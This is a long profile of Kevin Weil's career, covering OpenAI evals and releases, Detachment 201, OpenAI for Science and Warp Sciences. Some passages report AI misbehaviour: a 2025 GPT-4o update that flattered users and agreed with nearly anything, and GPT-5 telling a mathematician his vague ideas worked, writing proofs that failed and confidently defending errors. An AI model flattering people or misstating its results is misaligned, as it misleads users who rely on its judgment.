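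He also liked to ask what a person would do in the model's place. Reasoning models could take 20 seconds to answer, which was too long for users to stare at a blank screen but too short for them to do something else. A person asked a hard question doesn't go silent or recite every passing thought, so OpenAI had the model show a sentence or two about its progress. Weil defended the chat window, which critics thought primitive, on similar grounds. People can talk to almost anybody about almost anything, and he expected they could do the same with models, however intelligent the models became.

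### Evals, and the model that is right 60% of the time

The skill Weil most wanted product managers to learn was writing evals, tests that measure how reliably a model does a particular task. Unlike ordinary software, which gives the same result every time, a language model may answer the same question differently each time, and may be excellent at one task and poor at a similar one, so someone has to measure its reliability before deciding what to build.

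Weil said that a model with 60% accuracy calls for "a very different product" from one with 95% or 99.5%, according to the transcript quoted in Lenny Distilled's *OpenAI's CPO on how AI changes must-have skills, moats, coding, startup playbooks* (2025). At another event he used 99.95%, according to CEOInterviews.AI, a site that collects his interviews. The table applies all four figures to an invented shop that gets 10,000 refund requests.

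| Share of answers right | Wrong answers in 10,000 | Chance of getting ten steps in a row right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4,000 | 0.6% |
| 95% | 500 | 60% |
| 99.5% | 50 | 95% |
| 99.95% | 5 | 99.5% |

Suppose a clerk needs ten minutes to settle a refund from scratch and two minutes to check a draft. With the 60% model, the clerk spends two minutes checking each draft and another ten minutes redoing the 40% that are wrong, for an average of six minutes per request. That saves four minutes per request, so even a model this inaccurate is worth having, but only for drafts that a person always reads.

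With the 99.95% model, checking everything would take 333 hours and catch five mistakes, or about 67 hours per mistake. The shop should let the model pay the refunds itself and give customers an easy way to complain. A hospital using a model to set drug doses might find those 67 hours worth paying for, so the right product also depends on how much harm a mistake does. The last column shows why agents like Operator are harder to build than chatbots. If every step of a booking has to go right, a model that gets 95% of steps right will fail on four bookings in ten, assuming it can't notice and fix its own errors.

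Evals can also help train the model. For deep research, Weil's team wrote down difficult questions with excellent answers. OpenAI then fine-tuned the model, training it further toward such answers, and used the same questions to see whether it was improving. When the scores rose, the team knew it had a product. OpenAI did something similar with customer support, where a model fine-tuned on its help documents and on staff corrections handled most requests, so 30 to 40 people could support more than 400 million users, by Weil's account.

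He concluded that an AI product can only be as good as its evals. This also implies a mild criticism of him, because a team that measures the wrong thing will improve the wrong thing, as happened at OpenAI the same month.

### Agents, coding and AGI

To his credit, Weil made public forecasts that were specific enough to check. At Davos on January 21, 2025, he said that ChatGPT would go that year from answering questions to "doing things in the real world for you," such as filling out forms and booking restaurants, according to Axios' *2025 is the year of AI agents, OpenAI CPO says* (2025). Operator came out two days later, so he was describing a product that was close to release. The ability arrived on time, but people were slower to change how they used ChatGPT. That August, Weil described it as "a pretty reactive product" that waited for users to ask it something.

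He also said at Davos that OpenAI had needed only three months to get from o1 to o3 and that he expected even shorter gaps, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is already training o4 and expects "another big jump in capabilities"*. He was counting to the announcement of o3 in December 2024. Customers got the full model in April 2025 and GPT-5 nearly four months later, in August. The pace picked up late in the year, when GPT-5.2 came out a month after GPT-5.1.

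In March 2025, the hosts of the Indian YouTube show Overpowered asked Weil about Anthropic's prediction that AI would automate coding by 2027. He expected this sooner, and said AI would pass human coders for good by the end of 2025, according to Business Today's *Not 2027, coding will be automated as early as* (2025). Outlook Business' *AI to Surpass Human Coders by Year-End, Says OpenAI CPO Kevin Weil* makes clear that he meant competitive coding, in which contestants race to solve short, well-defined puzzles.

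He was right about the contests. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, while the best human team solved 11.

Weil's prediction also held up well for everyday programming, though the case is less clear-cut. In Lenny's Newsletter's *An AI state of the union*, the independent developer Simon Willison picked November 2025 as the month that changed software engineering. By February 2026 about 95% of the engineers on OpenAI's API team were using Codex, often with 10 to 20 agents running at once, according to StationLM's *Engineers are becoming sorcerers* (2026). By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading labs. Weil's "sooner than 2027" was correct if that counts as "automated", but engineers were still needed to choose the tasks and judge the results.

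He was much vaguer about AGI. He told Diamandis that one of OpenAI's definitions was whether AI could do "economically valuable tasks", like those that doctors, lawyers and bankers do every day. OpenAI's charter defines AGI more strictly, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The AI of late 2026 easily meets Weil's looser wording, and the AI of 2025 arguably did too. He said he would already choose the model over himself for many tasks but not for many others, and that the model was improving faster than he was.

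Weil said in that interview that OpenAI could see a path to AGI, but he gave no date. When Diamandis asked at the end whether the company had already reached it, Weil joked and the recording stopped. By comparison, Fortune (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that human-level AGI was five to ten years away. Weil was more willing to describe AGI as a product, one that would build a new interface for each task, discard it afterwards, and deal with most of his email before he woke up.

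He has said little about jobs that anyone could test. He expected product teams to hire more people who can fine-tune models, and he hoped AI would raise the number of people who can create software from 30 million to 300 million and then 3 billion, but he gave no date. He and Diamandis agreed that people freed from work wouldn't just sit around, any more than they did when machines took over the laundry. That may be true, but it only addresses boredom, and people who fear losing their jobs mostly worry about money.

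### Releasing early

When Weil discussed safety, he mostly defended releasing products early, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment. He told Diamandis that OpenAI would rather release AI as soon as it was ready than hold it back until it was fully formed. Users would find problems that no internal test could, and OpenAI would fix them. When GPT-5 came out, for example, people complained that its personality was "a little bit wooden", and OpenAI quickly released a warmer version.

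In an undated remark on CEOInterviews.AI, he added that OpenAI had a large safety team and let outside experts and government groups attack its models before release, "so we make more small mistakes rather than a big mistake." OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* makes the argument more fully. The company had once expected AGI to arrive at a single moment, which made extreme caution sensible. In 2019 it held back GPT-2, a weak model by today's standards, for fear of misuse. It now expected AI to improve in a series of steps, and to learn from each one how to make the next one safe.

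Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, attacked this reasoning in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He argued that even if progress is gradual overall, a new model can differ enough from the last that the old precautions stop working or no longer match the threat. He also argued that nobody should conclude from GPT-2 that caution is silly, and that when abilities grow exponentially, a company that waits for visible harm will respond too late.

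In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with nearly anything they said, then withdrew it within days. Some of its testers had felt something was off, but the measurements looked good and OpenAI had no eval for flattery at the time. Users spotted the problem almost at once, as Weil's argument predicts. But the flawed version had already reached an enormous number of people, some of whom were asking it about their health or their marriages. Early release works when mistakes show quickly and can be undone, but it helps much less with the kind Mowshowitz had in mind, where the first mistake may do severe damage.

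In another undated remark, Weil said it was "way too early" to burden American AI with rules when nobody knew what to regulate, and that the car industry took 40 years to discover the need for seat belts and airbags. The comparison is an odd one for an opponent of early regulation, because more than a million Americans died on the roads before the government required seat belts in new cars in 1968.

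He has said very little in public about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, or about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. He came closest in the April 2025 interview, when he said that most failures could wait for a better model but that failures that would be catastrophic justified extra protection now, an exception to his advice against scaffolding. He didn't say how likely he thought such failures were, and OpenAI's published positions don't establish his own views.

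### Detachment 201

On June 13, 2025, Weil became a lieutenant colonel in the US Army Reserve. The Army swore him in with Shyam Sankar and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officers of Palantir and Meta, and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI. The four were the first members of Detachment 201, a unit of technology executives who serve part-time as senior advisers, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025). The Army Reserve's caption to a photograph of the ceremony lists Weil's expertise as AI, growing technology platforms, satellites and geospatial technologies.

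Weil told Diamandis that Sankar had recruited him by phone. He thought the United States would gain nothing from having the best models if they went unused while China's army used worse ones everywhere. He could have advised the Army as a consultant, but he believed that wearing the uniform would give him a stronger sense of responsibility and a better understanding of how the Army worked. He planned to work on soldiers' physical performance, using AI to monitor and improve it. He said the Army had chosen each man's subject with conflicts of interest in mind.

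Critics objected mainly to those conflicts. The executives kept their jobs and didn't have to withdraw from their companies' dealings with the Defense Department, according to Military.com's *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025). Within days of the ceremony, OpenAI announced a defense contract worth up to $200 million. There's no evidence that Weil's commission had anything to do with the contract, and contracts of that size take longer than a few days to negotiate, but this was the kind of coincidence that concerned critics. The nearly two dozen officials, analysts and congressional aides who spoke to Military.com strongly supported bringing technical talent into uniform, but nearly all of them thought the Army had handled the launch badly. Several warned that any later deal with these companies would look like favoritism.

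Steve Warren, an Army spokesman, replied, "They're not making acquisition decisions," and said that favoring a company would defeat the purpose of encouraging competition. Another spokesman, Dave Butler, promised firewalls and said the four would work on broad questions such as how to recruit and train technical people, according to Breaking Defense's *Palantir, Meta, OpenAI execs to commission into Army reserve, form ‘Detachment 201’* (2025). He pointed out that the Army had often commissioned civilian experts during wars and was now doing so before one.

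This addresses the most obvious worry, that an executive might sign a contract with his own employer, but not the problem of access. An officer who regularly meets the Army's leaders learns what they want to buy and can shape how they think about it, even if he never sees a bid.

The first year's work made that harder to dismiss. Sampson reports in *US Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into innovation unit* that, according to the Army, the group had advised on data about munitions supplies, investment in the Army's own factories and depots, and strategy for autonomous systems and drone defense. These subjects are much closer to what the Army buys than recruitment is. The Army didn't say which of them Weil had worked on, if any.

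The Army was evidently satisfied with the program, and on June 10, 2026 it commissioned three more executives, one from Cloudflare, one from the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures and one who had helped lead AI research at Facebook, bringing the total to seven, according to The Next Web. The Navy planned a similar program, according to Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit*. By then Weil had left OpenAI, so the particular conflict of interest that had worried people no longer applied to him.

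## OpenAI for Science and Warp Sciences, 2025 to 2026

In early September 2025 Weil stepped down as chief product officer to start OpenAI for Science, a small unit in the company's research division. Its goal, according to his speaker biography on the Cisco site, was to build "the next great scientific instrument", an AI platform that speeds up discovery. He planned to hire a few leading academics who already relied on AI and could explain it to their colleagues.

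The move came weeks after Fidji Simo, who had run the grocery delivery company Instacart, arrived as OpenAI's chief executive of applications. She took charge of the products that Weil had been running, and he was to report to her. Weil presented the change as a chance to work on science, which is plausible because he had once started a physics doctorate. But his old job had also become smaller, so he had reason to look for another one.

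### His case for AI in science

Weil wanted scientists to do the next 25 years of research in five. He didn't think this required an AI as brilliant as Einstein, because most research consists of smaller jobs like reading, calculating and finding out that an idea doesn't work. A model that does those jobs faster also speeds up the research that depends on them.

In January 2026 Weil told MIT Technology Review that 2026 would be for science what 2025 had been for software engineering. At the start of 2025, he said, programmers who had AI write most of their code were early adopters, and a year later those who didn't were falling behind. He expected that within another year, scientists who weren't using AI heavily would be missing a chance to think better and faster.

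The comparison works best for subjects that consist mostly of thinking. Suppose a project takes ten months, four at a desk and six in a laboratory. If AI makes the desk work ten times faster, the project still takes 6.4 months. To do 25 years of research in five, laboratory work would also have to speed up, and a chatbot can do little to help with that. The unit's best results came from mathematics and theoretical physics.

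### The Erdős problems

OpenAI for Science's first public success turned into an embarrassment. Thomas Bloom keeps a website that lists over a thousand problems the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left unsolved and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025 the mathematicians Mark Sellke of OpenAI and Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University had GPT-5 search for solutions to every problem marked open. Sellke announced that they had found solutions to ten.

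Weil relayed the news on X, writing that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others, all of them open for decades.

In fact GPT-5 had found old papers in which people had already solved the ten problems. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) explains why mathematicians had missed these solutions. Erdős and a co-author had posed one problem in a 100-page paper that about 700 later works cite, and GPT-5 found the solution on the first try from a screenshot. The solution to another was a side comment in a 1961 paper, and most of the proof was in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated. The solution to a third followed from a 1984 paper that used different vocabulary and never mentioned Erdős.

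Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that "open" on his site meant only that he personally didn't know of a solution. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, OpenAI's rival, called the episode embarrassing. Weil deleted the post.

The mistake probably began with the word "found", which can mean either locating a solution or working one out. It was still careless, because Weil could have asked Sellke, who was a colleague, and ten solved Erdős problems would have been extraordinary enough news in 2025 to need checking.

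The search itself was useful. Weil later argued that science moves faster when people don't struggle with problems that somebody has already solved. He has a point, since Sawhney had spent time on an Erdős problem as a graduate student before discovering that it was solved. AI has since gone well beyond searching the literature, and by February 2026 an OpenAI model had proved a new formula in theoretical physics.

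### What GPT-5 did for researchers

A month after the deleted post, Weil and 13 co-authors published the Bubeck paper, a more careful account of what GPT-5 could do. It collects case studies in which researchers describe what they asked the model, what it got right and where they had to step in. The table covers five of them.

| Subject | What GPT-5 did | What people did, or what went wrong |
|---|---|---|
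| Optimization | Proved a stronger version of a new theorem in under 18 minutes | People had already proved the best possible version, in an update the model hadn't seen |
| Black holes | Found hidden symmetries in an equation | It first answered that there were none, and succeeded only after a physicist gave it an easier case |
| Immune cells | Suggested why an old experiment had come out strangely, and predicted the result of another | The laboratory had already run both experiments |
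| Erdős problem 848 | Contributed a new idea toward a proof | Sawhney and Sellke completed the proof, also using suggestions from three online commenters |
| Error-correcting codes | Proved half of an exact answer | Its proof matched one published almost three years earlier, which it didn't mention |

In the optimization case, the theorem concerned gradient descent, a method that finds the lowest point of a curve by repeatedly stepping downhill. It addressed how long the steps can be if no step is to gain more than the one before. The original paper proved that this condition holds for steps up to a certain length, here called 1, and that it can fail above 1.75. GPT-5 raised the proven limit to 1.5, closing two-thirds of the gap. Sébastien Bubeck, who ran the test, thought most experts would have needed a few days to do the same.

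In the collection, Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, reports that GPT-5 answered one of his questions in 22 seconds and saved him one to three hours. When he proposed ways to construct a certain kind of graph, it quickly explained why they would fail. But when he gave it vague ideas, it tended to tell him that they worked and then write proofs that failed when checked. He thought such models were "just beginning to be useful as research collaborators" but had not yet given him an idea that would merit joint authorship if it came from a human.

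Bubeck and colleagues also report four new results in mathematics, which they call modest. They warn that GPT-5 can make mistakes confidently and defend them, and that its answers may depend on small details of how a prompt is worded. The evidence shows that the model could help experts, but not how much faster science was moving overall. The researchers, half of whom worked for OpenAI, chose which cases to include, and nobody counted the failed attempts.

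### The gluon formula

The unit had a stronger result in February 2026. It concerned gluons, the particles that carry the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists use a quantity called a scattering amplitude to calculate how likely a collision is to produce particular particles. Each gluon can spin in one of two ways relative to its motion, labelled plus and minus. Physicists had often presumed that when one gluon is minus and the rest are plus, the amplitude is zero at "tree level", the simplest level of calculation.

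Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, show that this isn't always so. The work divided as follows:

1. The physicists found a gap in the standard argument. It depends on a mathematical choice that becomes impossible when the gluons' momenta line up in a special way. That can't happen in ordinary spacetime, but it can in a theoretical one with two dimensions of time.
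2. They derived a rule for calculating the amplitude for any number of gluons. The answers quickly became unwieldy, with two terms for four gluons, eight for five and 32 for six.
3. GPT-5.2 Pro, a publicly available model, conjectured a much simpler formula for one kind of event, in which a single minus gluon decays into plus gluons. With six gluons, the formula multiplies just four factors. The result is always 1, −1 or 0.
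4. An internal OpenAI model proved the formula.
5. The physicists checked the proof by hand and confirmed that the formula had several properties that such amplitudes must have.

The models supplied the paper's main formula and its proof, a much larger share of the work than in most of the GPT-5 cases. But the physicists chose the question, noticed the gap and produced the examples that the formula had to fit. They also wrote that the role of these amplitudes in the wider theory was not yet understood. Weil signed the paper "on behalf of OpenAI", which leaves unclear whether he did any of the physics.

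In March 2026, a follow-up paper, *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero*, extended the result to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. For five gravitons, a general expression of 44 terms simplifies in one special region to a product of three brackets.

### Prism, GPT-Rosalind and the end of the unit

OpenAI for Science also made Prism, a free website for writing scientific papers in LaTeX, the typesetting system that most mathematicians and physicists use. OpenAI released it in January 2026. Users could ask GPT-5.2, which had access to the whole paper, to revise a passage, look for related papers or turn a photograph of equations on a whiteboard into LaTeX code. Some researchers feared that such tools would flood journals with polished but worthless papers. Weil said that scientists would still be responsible for checking their references.

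GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, followed on April 16, 2026. It was meant to help researchers pull together published evidence, form hypotheses and plan experiments. At first, OpenAI offered it only to approved organizations.

Weil announced the next day that he was leaving. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) reported that OpenAI was reorganizing its sprawling range of products. Bill Peebles, who ran the video generator Sora, and Srinivas Narayanan, the chief technology officer for business applications, left the same day. OpenAI moved the science unit's work into other research groups and Prism's staff of about ten into the Codex team. Prism had been a separate product for less than three months, and the science unit had existed for seven and a half months.

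OpenAI described this as decentralizing the work and bringing its products together. The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* called "decentralised" a euphemism for dismantling. It reported that OpenAI was ending what its leaders called "side quests" to concentrate on ChatGPT, the API and business customers, and that the company expected to lose $14 billion that year.

These readings are compatible. OpenAI was clearly still pursuing science, since it had released GPT-Rosalind the day before. But it no longer wanted a separate unit with its own products, and running that unit was Weil's job. The change probably hurt Prism most, because a free editor for academics brings in little money and takes years to become part of how they work.

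Some articles from 2026 wrongly call Weil OpenAI's current product chief, a post he left in September 2025. The Next Web also says he joined OpenAI from Instagram, but he came from Planet Labs.

### Warp Sciences

Weil's next company, Warp Sciences, does the laboratory work that language models can't. It launched publicly on October 22, 2026, with $215 million from investors who valued it at $865 million including the new money, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M*. The company had about 20 employees and a laboratory in South San Francisco, but hadn't named a customer.

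Weil is chief executive of Warp Sciences. Kumar (2026) gives the backgrounds of Weil's three co-founders in *DJ Patil, Manohar Paluri co-found firm to accelerate drug discovery*. DJ Patil, the chief operating officer, was the US government's first chief data scientist. Manohar Paluri was a vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Solomon Reisberg led medicinal chemistry at Terremoto Biosciences. Lightspeed Venture Partners led the investment. Sarah Friar, whose hiring OpenAI had announced together with Weil's, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also invested their own money.

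Warp is a contract research organization, a company that does laboratory work for drugmakers for a fee. It doesn't develop drugs of its own. Its first service is part of lead optimization, the stage at which chemists turn a promising molecule into one worth testing as a medicine. Suppose a drugmaker has a molecule that blocks an enzyme tumors need, but the liver destroys it within an hour. Its chemists then repeat a cycle that ChemPartner's *Medicinal Chemistry*, a contractor's sales page, calls design, make, test and analyze:

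1. **Design:** The chemists work out which part of the molecule the liver attacks, and draw variants, or analogs, that might survive longer. One has a fluorine atom in place of a hydrogen atom at that spot.
2. **Make:** They produce each analog, often through several chemical reactions in a row, and purify it.
3. **Test:** They measure how well each analog blocks the enzyme, whether it also blocks enzymes it should leave alone, and how quickly liver cells break it down.
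4. **Analyze:** The fluorine analog lasts six hours but blocks the enzyme only half as well, so the chemists use that result to design the next batch.

They may need hundreds or thousands of analogs before one is good enough in every respect. AI can now propose analogs quickly, but somebody still has to make and test them.

Drugmakers have long sent this work to Chinese companies, especially WuXi AppTec, because they are cheaper and faster. In a 2024 survey of 124 biotech companies, 74% had contracts with Chinese companies for preclinical or clinical work, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Warp Sciences Raised $215 Million Before It Had a Product* (2026). Politics has made these contracts riskier. The BIOSECURE Act, signed in December 2025, restricts federal contracts and grants that involve certain foreign biotech companies. In June 2026 the Pentagon put WuXi AppTec on a list of companies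 it links to China's military, though a judge blocked the move in August. Weil said some drugmakers also worried about sharing sensitive data with Chinese contractors.

Warp plans to start with human chemists and gradually automate their work. The chemists will wear cameras and pressure-sensing gloves that record how they handle a flask or weigh a powder, and Warp will use the recordings to train robot arms to do the same tasks. The experiments will also show which reactions worked and how each analog behaved, and Warp will use these results to train models that predict what to try next. If this works, each round of experiments will make the laboratory more capable, so it can do more experiments.

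The plan rests on Weil's argument that chemistry lacks data. He said AI models were not yet changing drug chemistry as they were changing software engineering and mathematics, because chemistry depends so heavily on experiments. "The models need to see that data," he said. His OpenAI unit's record supports this argument. A mathematician can check a proof at a desk, but the immunologist in the GPT-5 paper could confirm the model's prediction only because his laboratory had already done the experiment. Weil's remark also in effect corrects his January forecast that 2026 would do for science what 2025 had done for software. Ten months into the year, he didn't think that had happened in chemistry.

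### Doubts about cost and reliability

It's less clear that Warp can supply the data at a price drugmakers will pay. O'Shei (2026) points out in *Warp Sciences bets robotics can onshore drug discovery* that laboratory robots have always had trouble with variety, such as thick liquids, delicate chemicals and reactions that yield less than expected. Every time a person has to intervene, the savings shrink. Suppose an analog takes five reactions, and a robot completes each one without help 95% of the time. The robot will finish only 77% of the analogs alone, and a chemist will have to help with the rest.

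Warp's costs will be highest at the start, when Californian chemists do most of the work. Reisberg has acknowledged that small American laboratories charge more than overseas ones, and Warp has to match overseas prices while also paying for robots and AI chips. It also can't rely on the BIOSECURE Act to bring in customers, because the act doesn't ban every Chinese contractor and many drugmakers can still choose a cheaper one.

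Nexithon Technologies cautions that lessons from one customer's molecules may not carry over to another's. Warp would need many customers before its models became useful to all of them. Those customers would also have to let Warp learn from their results, and a drugmaker that doesn't trust a Chinese contractor with its data may not want an American one training AI on it. At Planet Labs, Weil could sell the same satellite picture many times, but a drugmaker's test results are secret, so Warp can reuse them only through its models.

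The diagnosis is convincing, and the money gives Warp time to try. But in its first weeks, the company had not shown a robot doing routine chemistry for a paying customer or given a price to compare with WuXi AppTec's.

Weil also sits on several boards, including those of The Nature Conservancy, the networking equipment maker Cisco, and Stoke Space, which is developing a fully reusable rocket.
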